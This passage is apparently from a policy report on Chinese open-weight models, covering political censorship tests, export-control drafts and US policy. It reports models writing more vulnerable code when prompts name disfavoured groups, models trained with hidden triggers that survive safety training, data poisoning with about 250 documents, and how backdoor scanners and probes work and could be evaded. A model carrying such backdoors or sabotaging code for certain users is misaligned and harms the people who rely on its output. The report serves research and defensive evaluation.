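Other tests found less difference between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts and found almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. This may be because it tested chatbots, whose operators can add filters that don't come with the weights.

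Models can also censor by refusing to answer. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes a 2026 study in the journal PNAS Nexus that tested nine models on 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 percent of them, and the Western models at most 3 percent.

CAISI's test checks only for the Chinese government's narratives, so a US model could do well on it and still be slanted in other ways. Interconnects cites SpeechMap, a public project that tests how models respond to controversial requests, including ones about American politics. SpeechMap found that newer OpenAI models increasingly refused sensitive political prompts, and that an extra filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked nearly 60 percent of the project's prompts.

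Open weights at least let users try to correct a model's slant. Casademunt and colleagues made censored Qwen models more truthful with simple prompts and fine-tuning. According to Interconnects, though, the "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's models that Microsoft and Perplexity released improved on Chinese subjects but often got worse on others.

### Insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether irrelevant political details affect the code a model writes. The security company ran DeepSeek-R1 from its published weights so that no outside filter could interfere. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and wrote 121 versions of the sentence in the instructions that described who the code was for. The model did each task five times with each version. Another language model rated the code for security, and it agreed with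 a human reviewer 91 percent of the time on a sample of 85 answers.

When the instructions contained no political details, 19 percent of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote were vulnerable, compared with 27.2 percent when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, which is relative to the starting rate. The absolute increase is about eight percentage points.

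Each version of the sentence produced 250 programs, so a figure like 27.2 percent could be off by about five points either way by chance. An example picked from 121 results is also likely to partly reflect luck. But CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several details, including mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

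CrowdStrike says it doesn't know the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests a form of emergent misalignment, the effect Betley's team found in GPT-4o. Training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate these groups with something bad, which may have affected its code. CrowdStrike didn't test this explanation, but someone could by training a fully open model such as OLMo on similar political material and checking whether its code gets worse for the same groups.

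The consulting firm and defence contractor Booz Allen ran a similar comparison for *What's in America's Code?* (2026). It asked four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 to write software, with and without saying that the user worked for the US government. The figures below come from Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

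| Model | Change in vulnerabilities for a US government user |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 130% more |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 20% more |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5% more |
| Kimi K2.5 | About the same |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fewer |

Kimi K2.5 had the fewest vulnerabilities overall, fewer than Claude, so Chinese origin is a poor guide to how secure a model's code is. Booz Allen also accessed the Chinese models through online services, so its results may partly reflect what the hosts added.

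Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural and that Booz Allen had not published enough evidence for its causal claims. Lennart Heim, formerly of the research organisation RAND, found the study credible but thought the difference was probably small in practice. He added that users may reveal who they are without meaning to, for example when a coding agent reads a licence notice that names their agency.

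Neither study shows whether American models have the opposite bias. CrowdStrike's list of users includes people in Taiwan, Tibet and Hong Kong but nobody in mainland China. Booz Allen included only one American model. A fairer test would ask several American models to write code for a government agency in Beijing and for one in Washington.

### Hidden behaviour planted on purpose

A backdoor is a hidden rule that somebody trained into a model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker wants.

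In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, then tested whether safety training would remove the behaviour. Several kinds of standard safety training failed to do so. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the triggers included ordinary details such as the current year, so the models could pass a safety test and misbehave later.

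Researchers have since found better methods. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a linear probe that used a model's activations to predict when the model was about to misbehave. Given one triggered case and one normal case, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99 percent of the time, without any information about the trigger. Specialised training has also removed some backdoors whose triggers the defenders did not know.

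Someone other than the developer could also plant a backdoor in a model. Staheli (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, described how attackers can put misleading text online in the hope that developers will include it in their training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models needed no more than the smaller ones, although they had trained on far more clean text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so planting subtler behavior might take more documents. Still, a backdoor in Qwen would not necessarily come from Alibaba, and outsiders could try to plant one in an American model in the same way.

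Nobody appears to have publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model. According to Help Net Security, Booz Allen acknowledges that its evidence does not show one. Heim called it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted the triggers in Booz Allen's test. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, called this part of their report "a bit handwavy" and replied that any AI system may have risks that are hard to detect. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have published.

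Finding a trigger would not be enough to prove intent, since the political phrases CrowdStrike tested already work a little like one, probably by accident. A very specific trigger that produced something useful to an attacker, such as code that always contains the same vulnerability, would be much harder to explain as a side effect. Poisoned training examples or testimony from someone at the company would be even stronger evidence.

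### What inspection can and can't find

In a letter on open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) argues that openness can make AI safer because many people can examine a model and fix its weaknesses, as they do with open-source software. But nobody knows how to read a model's weights in full, and they contain no individual lines to check, whereas a programmer can read source code and find a line that sends a password to a stranger.

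Inspection can still reveal a good deal. When CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 a request involving Falun Gong, the model planned an answer in its written reasoning and then refused to give it. CrowdStrike was running the weights itself, so it could conclude that the refusal came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

Software can also search weights for backdoors. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) relies on three patterns:

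- The model pays unusual attention to the trigger, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt.
- The model has often memorised the examples that someone used to plant the backdoor, and can be made to repeat them.
- Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour.

The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how well they fit these patterns. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

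How much a clean scan should reassure someone depends on how often the scanner misses a backdoor. Suppose a user thinks there is a probability p that a model has one, and the scanner misses a share m of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. After a clean scan, the probability is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If a model has a 10 percent chance of containing a backdoor, and the scanner misses 12 percent of backdoors, as in Microsoft's test, a clean scan lowers that chance to 1.3 percent. But a capable attacker could design a backdoor to avoid the scanner. If that raised the miss rate to 90 percent, the chance after a clean scan would still be 9 percent.

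Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output. The backdoor that most worries governments, one that makes a model write insecure code, is harder to find because insecure code can take many forms. The largest model in the test had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 200 times as many. Resilience Media (2026) describes a multi-round research programme in which another method, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, became less effective as models grew.

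Incomplete triggers don't always set off the hidden behaviour either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a different detection method on a copy of one of the *Sleeper Agents* models. The method correctly identified phrases about deployment, which resembled the trigger, but none of them set off the behaviour, so an investigator would have had a good clue but no proof.

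Researchers can't find a trigger by trying every phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 32 years. A trigger could also be a situation, such as a date or a type of customer.

Researchers who find a trigger may still not understand how it works. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a team at the French research institute Inria studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Sparse autoencoders identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Removing a suspicious-looking feature may therefore leave the backdoor in place.

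If developers released their training data, investigators could search it for the examples that planted a backdoor. According to Interconnects, Chinese developers can't fully convince Western companies that their models are safe without releasing this data. Investigators would still have to recognise a suspicious document among trillions of tokens and trust that the developer had published everything.

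### The same questions about American models

Most of these limits depend on what a developer publishes, not where it is based.

| Model | Can outsiders scan the weights? | Can they search the training data? | Can users keep their data on their own machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Yes | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss (US) | Yes | No | Yes |
| OLMo (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (US) | No | No | No |
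| Qwen4-Max Preview (China) | No | No | No |

Microsoft's scanner needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or OpenAI's closed models and have to trust the developers' own checks.

An American company may still have good reason to trust Anthropic more than Alibaba. It can sue Anthropic in an American court, and it may worry about what the Chinese government could require of Alibaba. These are reasons to think Anthropic is less likely to plant something in its model, but they aren't evidence that anyone has examined either model and found nothing planted. A company in Brazil might also weigh them differently.

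### What careful users do

According to Uren, the food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that when it handles Chinese models, it checks files against cryptographic hashes, allows only secure file formats, and treats whatever a model writes or proposes to do as untrusted.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. If even one number in the weights changes, the hash almost certainly changes too. A matching hash shows that nobody altered the file after the developer published it, but it cannot be used to check what the developer put there.

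Some file formats allow model files to contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as someone loads them. Safer formats hold only the model's weights. Some models also come with their own code, which needs the same checks as any other downloaded program.

Careful users also run the model on an isolated machine, without access to the internet or to passwords it doesn't need. This limits the damage from a backdoor or a hijacked agent, but it doesn't help if someone copies insecure code from the model into a product. For that, users need ordinary security tools and a person to review the code before it is used, as they would for code from Claude.

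CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they plan to use it, because general benchmarks can miss problems like the one CrowdStrike found. A company could give the model the same coding tasks with and without the company's name and files, and compare the number of flaws in the code.

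## How China controls the release of weights

Companies can test and isolate the Chinese models they have downloaded, but they have no say in whether new ones are released. The Chinese government does have a say, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on the core technology of the country's largest AI models, including their weights. The proposal included an easier route for developers that want to publish the weights. The controls were still a draft in early December, but exports of the same technologies already had to be registered.

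### Influence, know-how and security

In his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the second of the speech's four points was about security and control. Graham Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina project, thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Some observers took Xi's call for open source as a promise that Chinese models would stay open, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes his support as unconditional.

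Open releases give China influence as well as commercial benefits. They put Chinese technology into products around the world and may make the people who build on it friendlier towards China.

Open models also carry risks, and Webster thinks some worry Beijing more than others. He doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because the state already monitors the domestic internet closely and the strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He considers cyberattacks a more likely reason for a crackdown. Criminals or foreign governments could use a Chinese model against Chinese systems, and a disaster traced to a Chinese model could hurt the country's reputation, as the Covid pandemic did. A demonstration that a model could help make a new pathogen might also alarm officials, though they could respond by requiring developers to filter training data instead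 of stopping releases.

Webster adds that Chinese models' lag behind American ones may reassure officials. If US companies are about six months ahead, they should run into any dangerous surprises first, which would give Beijing time to hold back a Chinese release. But officials would have to hear about the problem in time, and Chinese models might fail in different ways.

China also wants to protect its companies' know-how. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi tied protecting intellectual property to national security. In a recent example, a Chinese security review led to the reversal of Meta's December 2025 agreement to buy Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that had moved to Singapore.

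This aim conflicts with open weights less than it seems to. Companies that publish weights usually keep their training data and code private, so the government can allow the release and still try to stop foreigners from learning how the companies trained the models.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which will be based there. The UN secretary-general attended. Homeland Security Newswire argues that China's main contribution is its collection of open-weight models, the largest in the world, and that the new organisation gives China a way to spread them abroad. It warns that the organisation could also ration access to them.

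The October export proposal already treats members differently. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints a Q&A in which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) promises members easier terms for exports they need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. Membership makes no difference to weights that anyone can download, but it could matter for things developers don't publish, such as training methods, or for help installing a large model.

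### Standards and safety rules at home

China regulates domestic AI services in some detail, especially their political content, but its rules on publishing weights are much less developed. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the national standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them, and the planning ministry has linked open-source sharing to compliance systems. These rules could matter a great deal if they require safety tests before publication, but they will matter less if they are voluntary, as many Chinese standards are.

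Other standards deal with how people use AI. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) orders work on 29 mandatory standards, including one on basic security requirements for applications of AI agents. A company that deploys an agent in China would have to meet that standard, but it doesn't cover whether a developer can publish a model. Ding and Anderson report that in early November the planning ministry said it was speeding up safety standards and ethical guidelines for developers and wanted security measures built in during development.

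### Meetings in July

The first sign of limits on releases came in a Reuters report in July, which Webster examined in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* Three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had led meetings with AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting foreign access to advanced models. Two said the meetings covered both closed and more open models. They also said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether any would take effect.

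Webster suggested watching for two signs of government pressure: a switch to closed releases by a laboratory that used to publish its best model, and evidence that open models came with limits the government had required.

### Announcement 48

MOFCOM made its plans public three months later, on 16 October, in a joint announcement with the Ministry of Science and Technology, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), known in English as Announcement 48. The ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies can't export or can export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. Six of the AI technologies would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

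MOFCOM says the revision is routine and isn't aimed at any country. It has updated the catalogue repeatedly since 2001. In 2020 it added algorithms after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's US assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). More recent additions have mostly covered rare earths, magnets and batteries.

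The public could comment until 15 November. No final catalogue appears to have come out by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still calls the announcement a consultation draft, though the article seems to have been written before comments closed.

The registration duty, by contrast, took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue does. It covers all 40 technologies, including exports that a company had started but not finished by that date. A company must register with MOFCOM before it does any of the following:

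- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad
- licenses technology in China for use abroad
- lets the technology come under a foreign owner or controller, as in the Manus deal
- exports it in any other way that MOFCOM later specifies

Companies have to judge for themselves whether they are covered. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering is different from getting a licence, and that the proposed bans and restrictions don't yet apply. ChinaTalk found no similar duty attached to any earlier revision of the catalogue, and thinks the government is collecting information to help it decide what to license.

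### Which models would need a licence

The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of certain large models. This includes the weights, important copies saved during training, source code, architecture and methods for making the model train or run more efficiently. A model needs to meet only one of three tests:

1. It took at least 10²⁶ operations to train.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
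3. Its capability is at a leading level globally, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top 10.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 20 October. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is a fifth of that threshold but exceeds the EU's lower threshold for extra safety duties. Mixture-of-experts designs make the Chinese threshold harder to reach. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach it.

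The parameter test counts a model's total parameters, so it covers more of the leading Chinese models. ChinaTalk found four above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, and The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A developer could avoid this test by building a model just under the limit, perhaps with more active parameters to make up for the smaller total.

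Such a model might still rank in the top 10. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised skill, global usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 has only 750 billion parameters, but it could need a licence if it did well on one respected coding test. A fairly weak model could need one because it is widely used. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the international law firm Akin, notes that the relevant ranking is the one at the time of export. The same weights could therefore need a licence in March but not in September, once better models had pushed them out of the top 10.

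Training data can also bring a model under the rules, whatever its size. The draft would ban exports of models offered as services if they were trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category, and require a licence for those trained on "important data", which could endanger national security or the economy if leaked. These restrictions can apply even if the data never leaves China. The draft exempts important data that anyone can legally obtain and, under several conditions, models whose training data is no more than 0.1 percent important data. The Straits Times describes important data and large size as parts of a single test, but both law firms treat them as separate tests, which would cover more models.

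### Bans on offensive hacking tools

The proposed bans cover AI technology that writes malicious code and changes it to escape detection, if the technology meets certain performance thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. MOFCOM says it wants to keep such technology away from non-state groups and other malicious users. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need only a licence. Defenders use it too, and a complete ban would make it harder for Chinese security companies to work abroad.

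A general-purpose model doesn't clearly fit either category. Kimi K3 can build software attacks, but Moonshot doesn't sell it as a hacking tool. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to look at a technology's measured performance, actual functions and intended use, not just its name. If officials counted a model like Kimi K3 as banned malicious-code technology, its developer couldn't use the automatic licence for open releases, which covers only restricted technologies. A developer that wants to publish its weights therefore has a reason to make the model clearly worse at offensive hacking.

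### Kimi K3 and a successor

People's Daily Online's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model in the world when it came out in July. The table applies the draft to K3 and to a hypothetical, unreleased successor of the same size from Moonshot, assuming that neither model counts as a banned hacking tool or was trained on core data.

| Question | Kimi K3 | Unreleased successor |
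|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations? | No, by current estimates | Probably not |
| At least 2 trillion parameters? | Yes | Yes |
| In a global top 10? | Probably, for at least one skill | Probably |
| Are the weights already public? | Yes | No |
| Would exporting the weights need a licence? | No | Yes, but an automatic one if Moonshot publishes them |

K3 meets the draft's size threshold, but the draft excludes AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that the exclusion applies to both past and future open releases. It wouldn't cover the parts of K3 that Moonshot hasn't released, so Moonshot would still need a licence to give a foreign partner K3's private training code.

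The treatment of the successor would depend on how Moonshot took it abroad.

| What Moonshot does with the successor | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it through an API, app or website | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on phones or computers | No export licence |
| Runs the full model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Automatic licence proposed |
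| Gives the weights privately to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

For an ordinary licence, Moonshot would have to apply before serious negotiations with the customer, and local officials would have up to 30 business days to decide. After signing a contract, it would have to apply again, and MOFCOM would have up to 15 more business days, for a total of up to about nine weeks of official review. With an automatic licence, MOFCOM says, companies could generally export as soon as they filed. The draft would therefore make it easier to publish weights openly than to sell them to a single customer abroad. But a closed model offered through an API would need no export licence, so companies might find it simplest not to publish their weights.

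Moonshot has already published a successor of the same size, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the weights in November, after the registration duty had begun but before any licence requirement. ChinaTalk had predicted that companies might hurry to release large models before the final rule. It isn't clear whether Moonshot released K3.1 Pro early for this reason, or whether it had to register the model.

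### Publishing as a kind of export

An ordinary technology export has a seller, a buyer, a destination and usually a contract. When a developer posts weights online, it doesn't know who will download them or where, and it may never sign an agreement with anyone. Nobody can recall the copies, so the government can effectively control a release only before the developer first publishes the weights.

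MOFCOM's basic question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and published weights clearly can. An open licence also permits people abroad to use Chinese technology, which looks like the second reason for registration. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing a model's weights as an example. But companies that register are asked for the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, and a developer publishing weights may not know any of these. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may mean open-source releases or code that companies share with their foreign offices. Akin considers it unsettled which activities companies must register.

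MOFCOM has proposed an automatic licence for making AI technology open source. This suggests that it regards publication as an export, since the licence would otherwise be unnecessary. The licence doesn't exist yet, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on it until MOFCOM publishes the final rules.

MOFCOM hasn't explained whether it could delay or refuse an automatic licence, or whether a model with commercial conditions counts as open source, and the answers could decide whether the licence is useful. Moonshot requires larger hosting companies to sign an agreement before they offer K3.1 Pro, so officials might view a similar future release partly as a private licensing deal. If Moonshot fine-tuned the public K3 weights on new private data, the result would contain both public and unpublished technology and might need its own licence.

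### What companies have changed

Chinese developers have become more cautious since the summer. Ding and Anderson link the October proposal to Alibaba's decision to keep the weights of Qwen4-Max Preview private and to the reduced hacking ability of Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. The timing supports this link better for some of these changes than for others.

Alibaba had a commercial reason to keep its best model closed. By April, well before the reported meetings with MOFCOM, it had already kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed. Webster thinks this is most likely because Alibaba owns a large cloud business and can earn more by serving the model itself. After the meetings, Alibaba opened the weights of a Qwen 3.8 Max model, which would be odd if officials had told it to stop releasing weights. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro under the same draft rules as Alibaba, and MiniMax said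 in December that it planned to open M4. Political pressure may have influenced Alibaba's latest decision, but Alibaba's own business better explains the differences between the companies.

The reductions in hacking ability are harder to explain commercially, since businesses pay for models that can find weaknesses in their software. The draft gives developers a reason to remove the skills most useful for attacks, and Tencent released Hy4 within weeks of it. Moonshot may have decided earlier, because training a model the size of K3.1 Pro usually takes months. It probably began leaving out cybersecurity data before 16 October, unless it did so only in a late stage of training.

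Z.ai's security review of GLM-5.3 in August came after the meetings that Z.ai reportedly attended but before the October draft, so it can't have been a response to the draft. Concern about misuse could also have caused all these changes without a government order. American companies were restricting their best hacking models at the same time, and Chinese developers would suffer if foreign customers linked their models to attacks. Alibaba's closed release and the reduced hacking skills resemble Webster's two signs of government pressure, but nobody has published evidence that officials required either.

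### Whether Beijing means to stop open releases

Some evidence suggests the government is preparing to restrict open models. The companies and MOFCOM reportedly discussed limits on them in July, and the 2-trillion-parameter threshold covers some of the largest models Chinese companies have published. The top-10 test could cover many more. Charles Li, an analyst at the security research company TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets that need tighter export controls.

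The other view is that Beijing wants the power to stop releases but doesn't plan to use it widely now. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that the government is making clear it can cut off the supply. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors similarly told The Straits Times that the proposal was "more than routine maintenance". He thinks Beijing is showing that better relations with the West won't stop it from acting in industries where it has a growing advantage.

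The draft fits this second view better. MOFCOM proposed to treat open releases more leniently than private sales of the same weights, though it could have left out the automatic licence or made open releases go through the ordinary process. Moonshot was also still able to release K3.1 Pro, a model above the size threshold, a few weeks after the announcement.

Even if MOFCOM rarely or never refuses a licence, its power to do so may lead developers to publish fewer models, or weaker ones. A developer planning a 5-trillion-parameter model has to consider that the rules may be stricter by the time it finishes training. It can reduce that risk by offering the model only through an API or by removing abilities that might worry officials.

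Late releases alone would be poor evidence of a crackdown, because Z.ai and Moonshot already expect delays from a chip shortage. Better evidence would be a final catalogue without the automatic licence, or MOFCOM holding back a finished model that its developer had promised to publish. For researchers who depend on new Chinese weights, the first sign to watch is how the final rules treat open releases, and the second is how long the first model above 2 trillion parameters takes to get its licence.

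## How the United States responds to Chinese open models

The US government has no say in which models China's Ministry of Commerce licenses, but it has four ways to change how much Americans depend on Chinese models. It can limit what American developers release, limit the use of foreign weights, cut off foreign developers' access to the chips and technology they need, or support American open models.

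| Lever | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American releases | Federal limits on publishing weights | None |
| Use of foreign weights | Removal of DeepSeek from federal systems | In force |
| Use of foreign weights | Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work | Recommended by two House chairmen |
| Use of foreign weights | Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in the administration |
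| Developers' inputs | Entity List entry for DeepSeek | Approved by a committee in 2025 but held back |
| Developers' inputs | Sanctions over distillation | Threatened |
| Developers' inputs | Licences for chips in overseas data centres | In force |
| Developers' inputs | Chip controls in the annual defence bill | Under negotiation |
| American open models | Bill to promote them | Advanced in Congress in September |

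### Limits on American releases

In October 2023 President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study the risks and benefits of open weights. In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the NTIA advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet. Like Kapoor and colleagues, it focused on marginal risk. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Restrictions would also have had a downside, because open weights let small companies, researchers and people with private data use AI without depending on a few large providers.

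The NTIA wanted officials to keep collecting evidence, judge it against agreed warning signs, and act if the risks grew. CAISI's tests of Chinese models now provide some of that evidence.

Some members of Congress wanted limits sooner. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the military, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said this showed the need for the ENFORCE Act. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, the act could effectively have stopped American developers from releasing open weights. Congress did not pass the act. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in China's draft, but exempted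 published weights. The Trump administration then stopped enforcing the rule.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, went further than the NTIA and encouraged open releases. It argued that start-ups can adapt an open model without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and agencies can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and that academic research relies on access to weights. Open models could also become global standards, so the administration wanted the leading ones to be American. The plan left developers to decide whether to release a model.

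The United States can hope to set global standards only if American companies publish models that people abroad want to use, and by the end of 2025 users clearly preferred the Chinese ones.

The US government now seems to scrutinize open models less than closed ones. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) noted that the government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open models, and argued that it should include them. The argument is good because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a legal safe harbour for American open weights. A safe harbour generally protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. If those conditions included testing a model's resistance to tampering, the safe harbour could make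 releases safer as well as more common.

### DeepSeek on government systems

The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after R1 came out. The Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and states including Texas and Virginia also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. New York and Tennessee restricted its use by government staff. That December, Congress used the annual defence bill to require the removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days, according to Lawfare.

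The broadest order so far came from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. DHS issued the order on 24 July 2026 but did not publish it until 20 October. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies had 60 days from the date of issue to request an exception, so the deadline passed about four weeks before publication. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders, but Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the DHS order as broader because it also covers other companies' products developed using "DeepSeek implementations".

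Government contractors have to check whether they or their subcontractors use DeepSeek products. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many of them must report any such product within three business days of finding it. The order doesn't restrict private businesses or individuals outside government work.

Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's hosted service. Its servers are in China, it collects personal details when people open accounts, and employees might type sensitive information into it. These reasons don't apply to an agency that runs the weights on its own computers. DHS also said that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), concerned flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which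 are not evidence about the weights.

The order names only DeepSeek. In September Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. If the danger comes from Chinese law or hidden behaviour in the weights, there is little reason to remove DeepSeek's models but leave Alibaba's.

### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chair of the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They wanted to know why American companies use Chinese open models and, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), whether American policy leaves those companies a good alternative. The chairmen reached five findings, and outsiders can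 check more of the evidence for some than for others.

| Finding | Evidence outsiders can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| American companies already use Chinese open models widely, and much of this use is hard to track | Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models | How much companies use models on their own servers or buy directly from developers |
| Cost, customisation and performance drive adoption, and the US has no competitive alternative | Published prices and test results | What it costs a company to run the models itself |
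| Much of China's progress comes from copying American models, and American firms help supply training data | Accusations by Anthropic and OpenAI, and a September advisory by US security agencies | How much the copying helped |
| China spreads open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent | Chinese policy documents and licence terms | Why each company publishes its weights |
| The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them | US government tests of hacking skills | Whether anyone has planted hidden behaviour |

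The findings about use and cost have the best public support. According to Uren, open-weight models handled 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, and most of those models were Chinese. The chairmen warn that this figure could greatly understate the use of Chinese models because it excludes companies that run the weights themselves. But it could also overstate their share of the market, since people who use OpenRouter are looking for alternatives and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

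The chairmen also studied three companies in detail. They gathered documents, written answers and briefings from each.

- Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support. It told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility".
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.
- DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models and sends some internal tasks to Kimi.

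All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Their answers are good evidence of why these companies use Chinese models, but not of how common such use is, because all three were already known to use them. Airbnb also told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly" on American models and that it uses Chinese ones only through approved US providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

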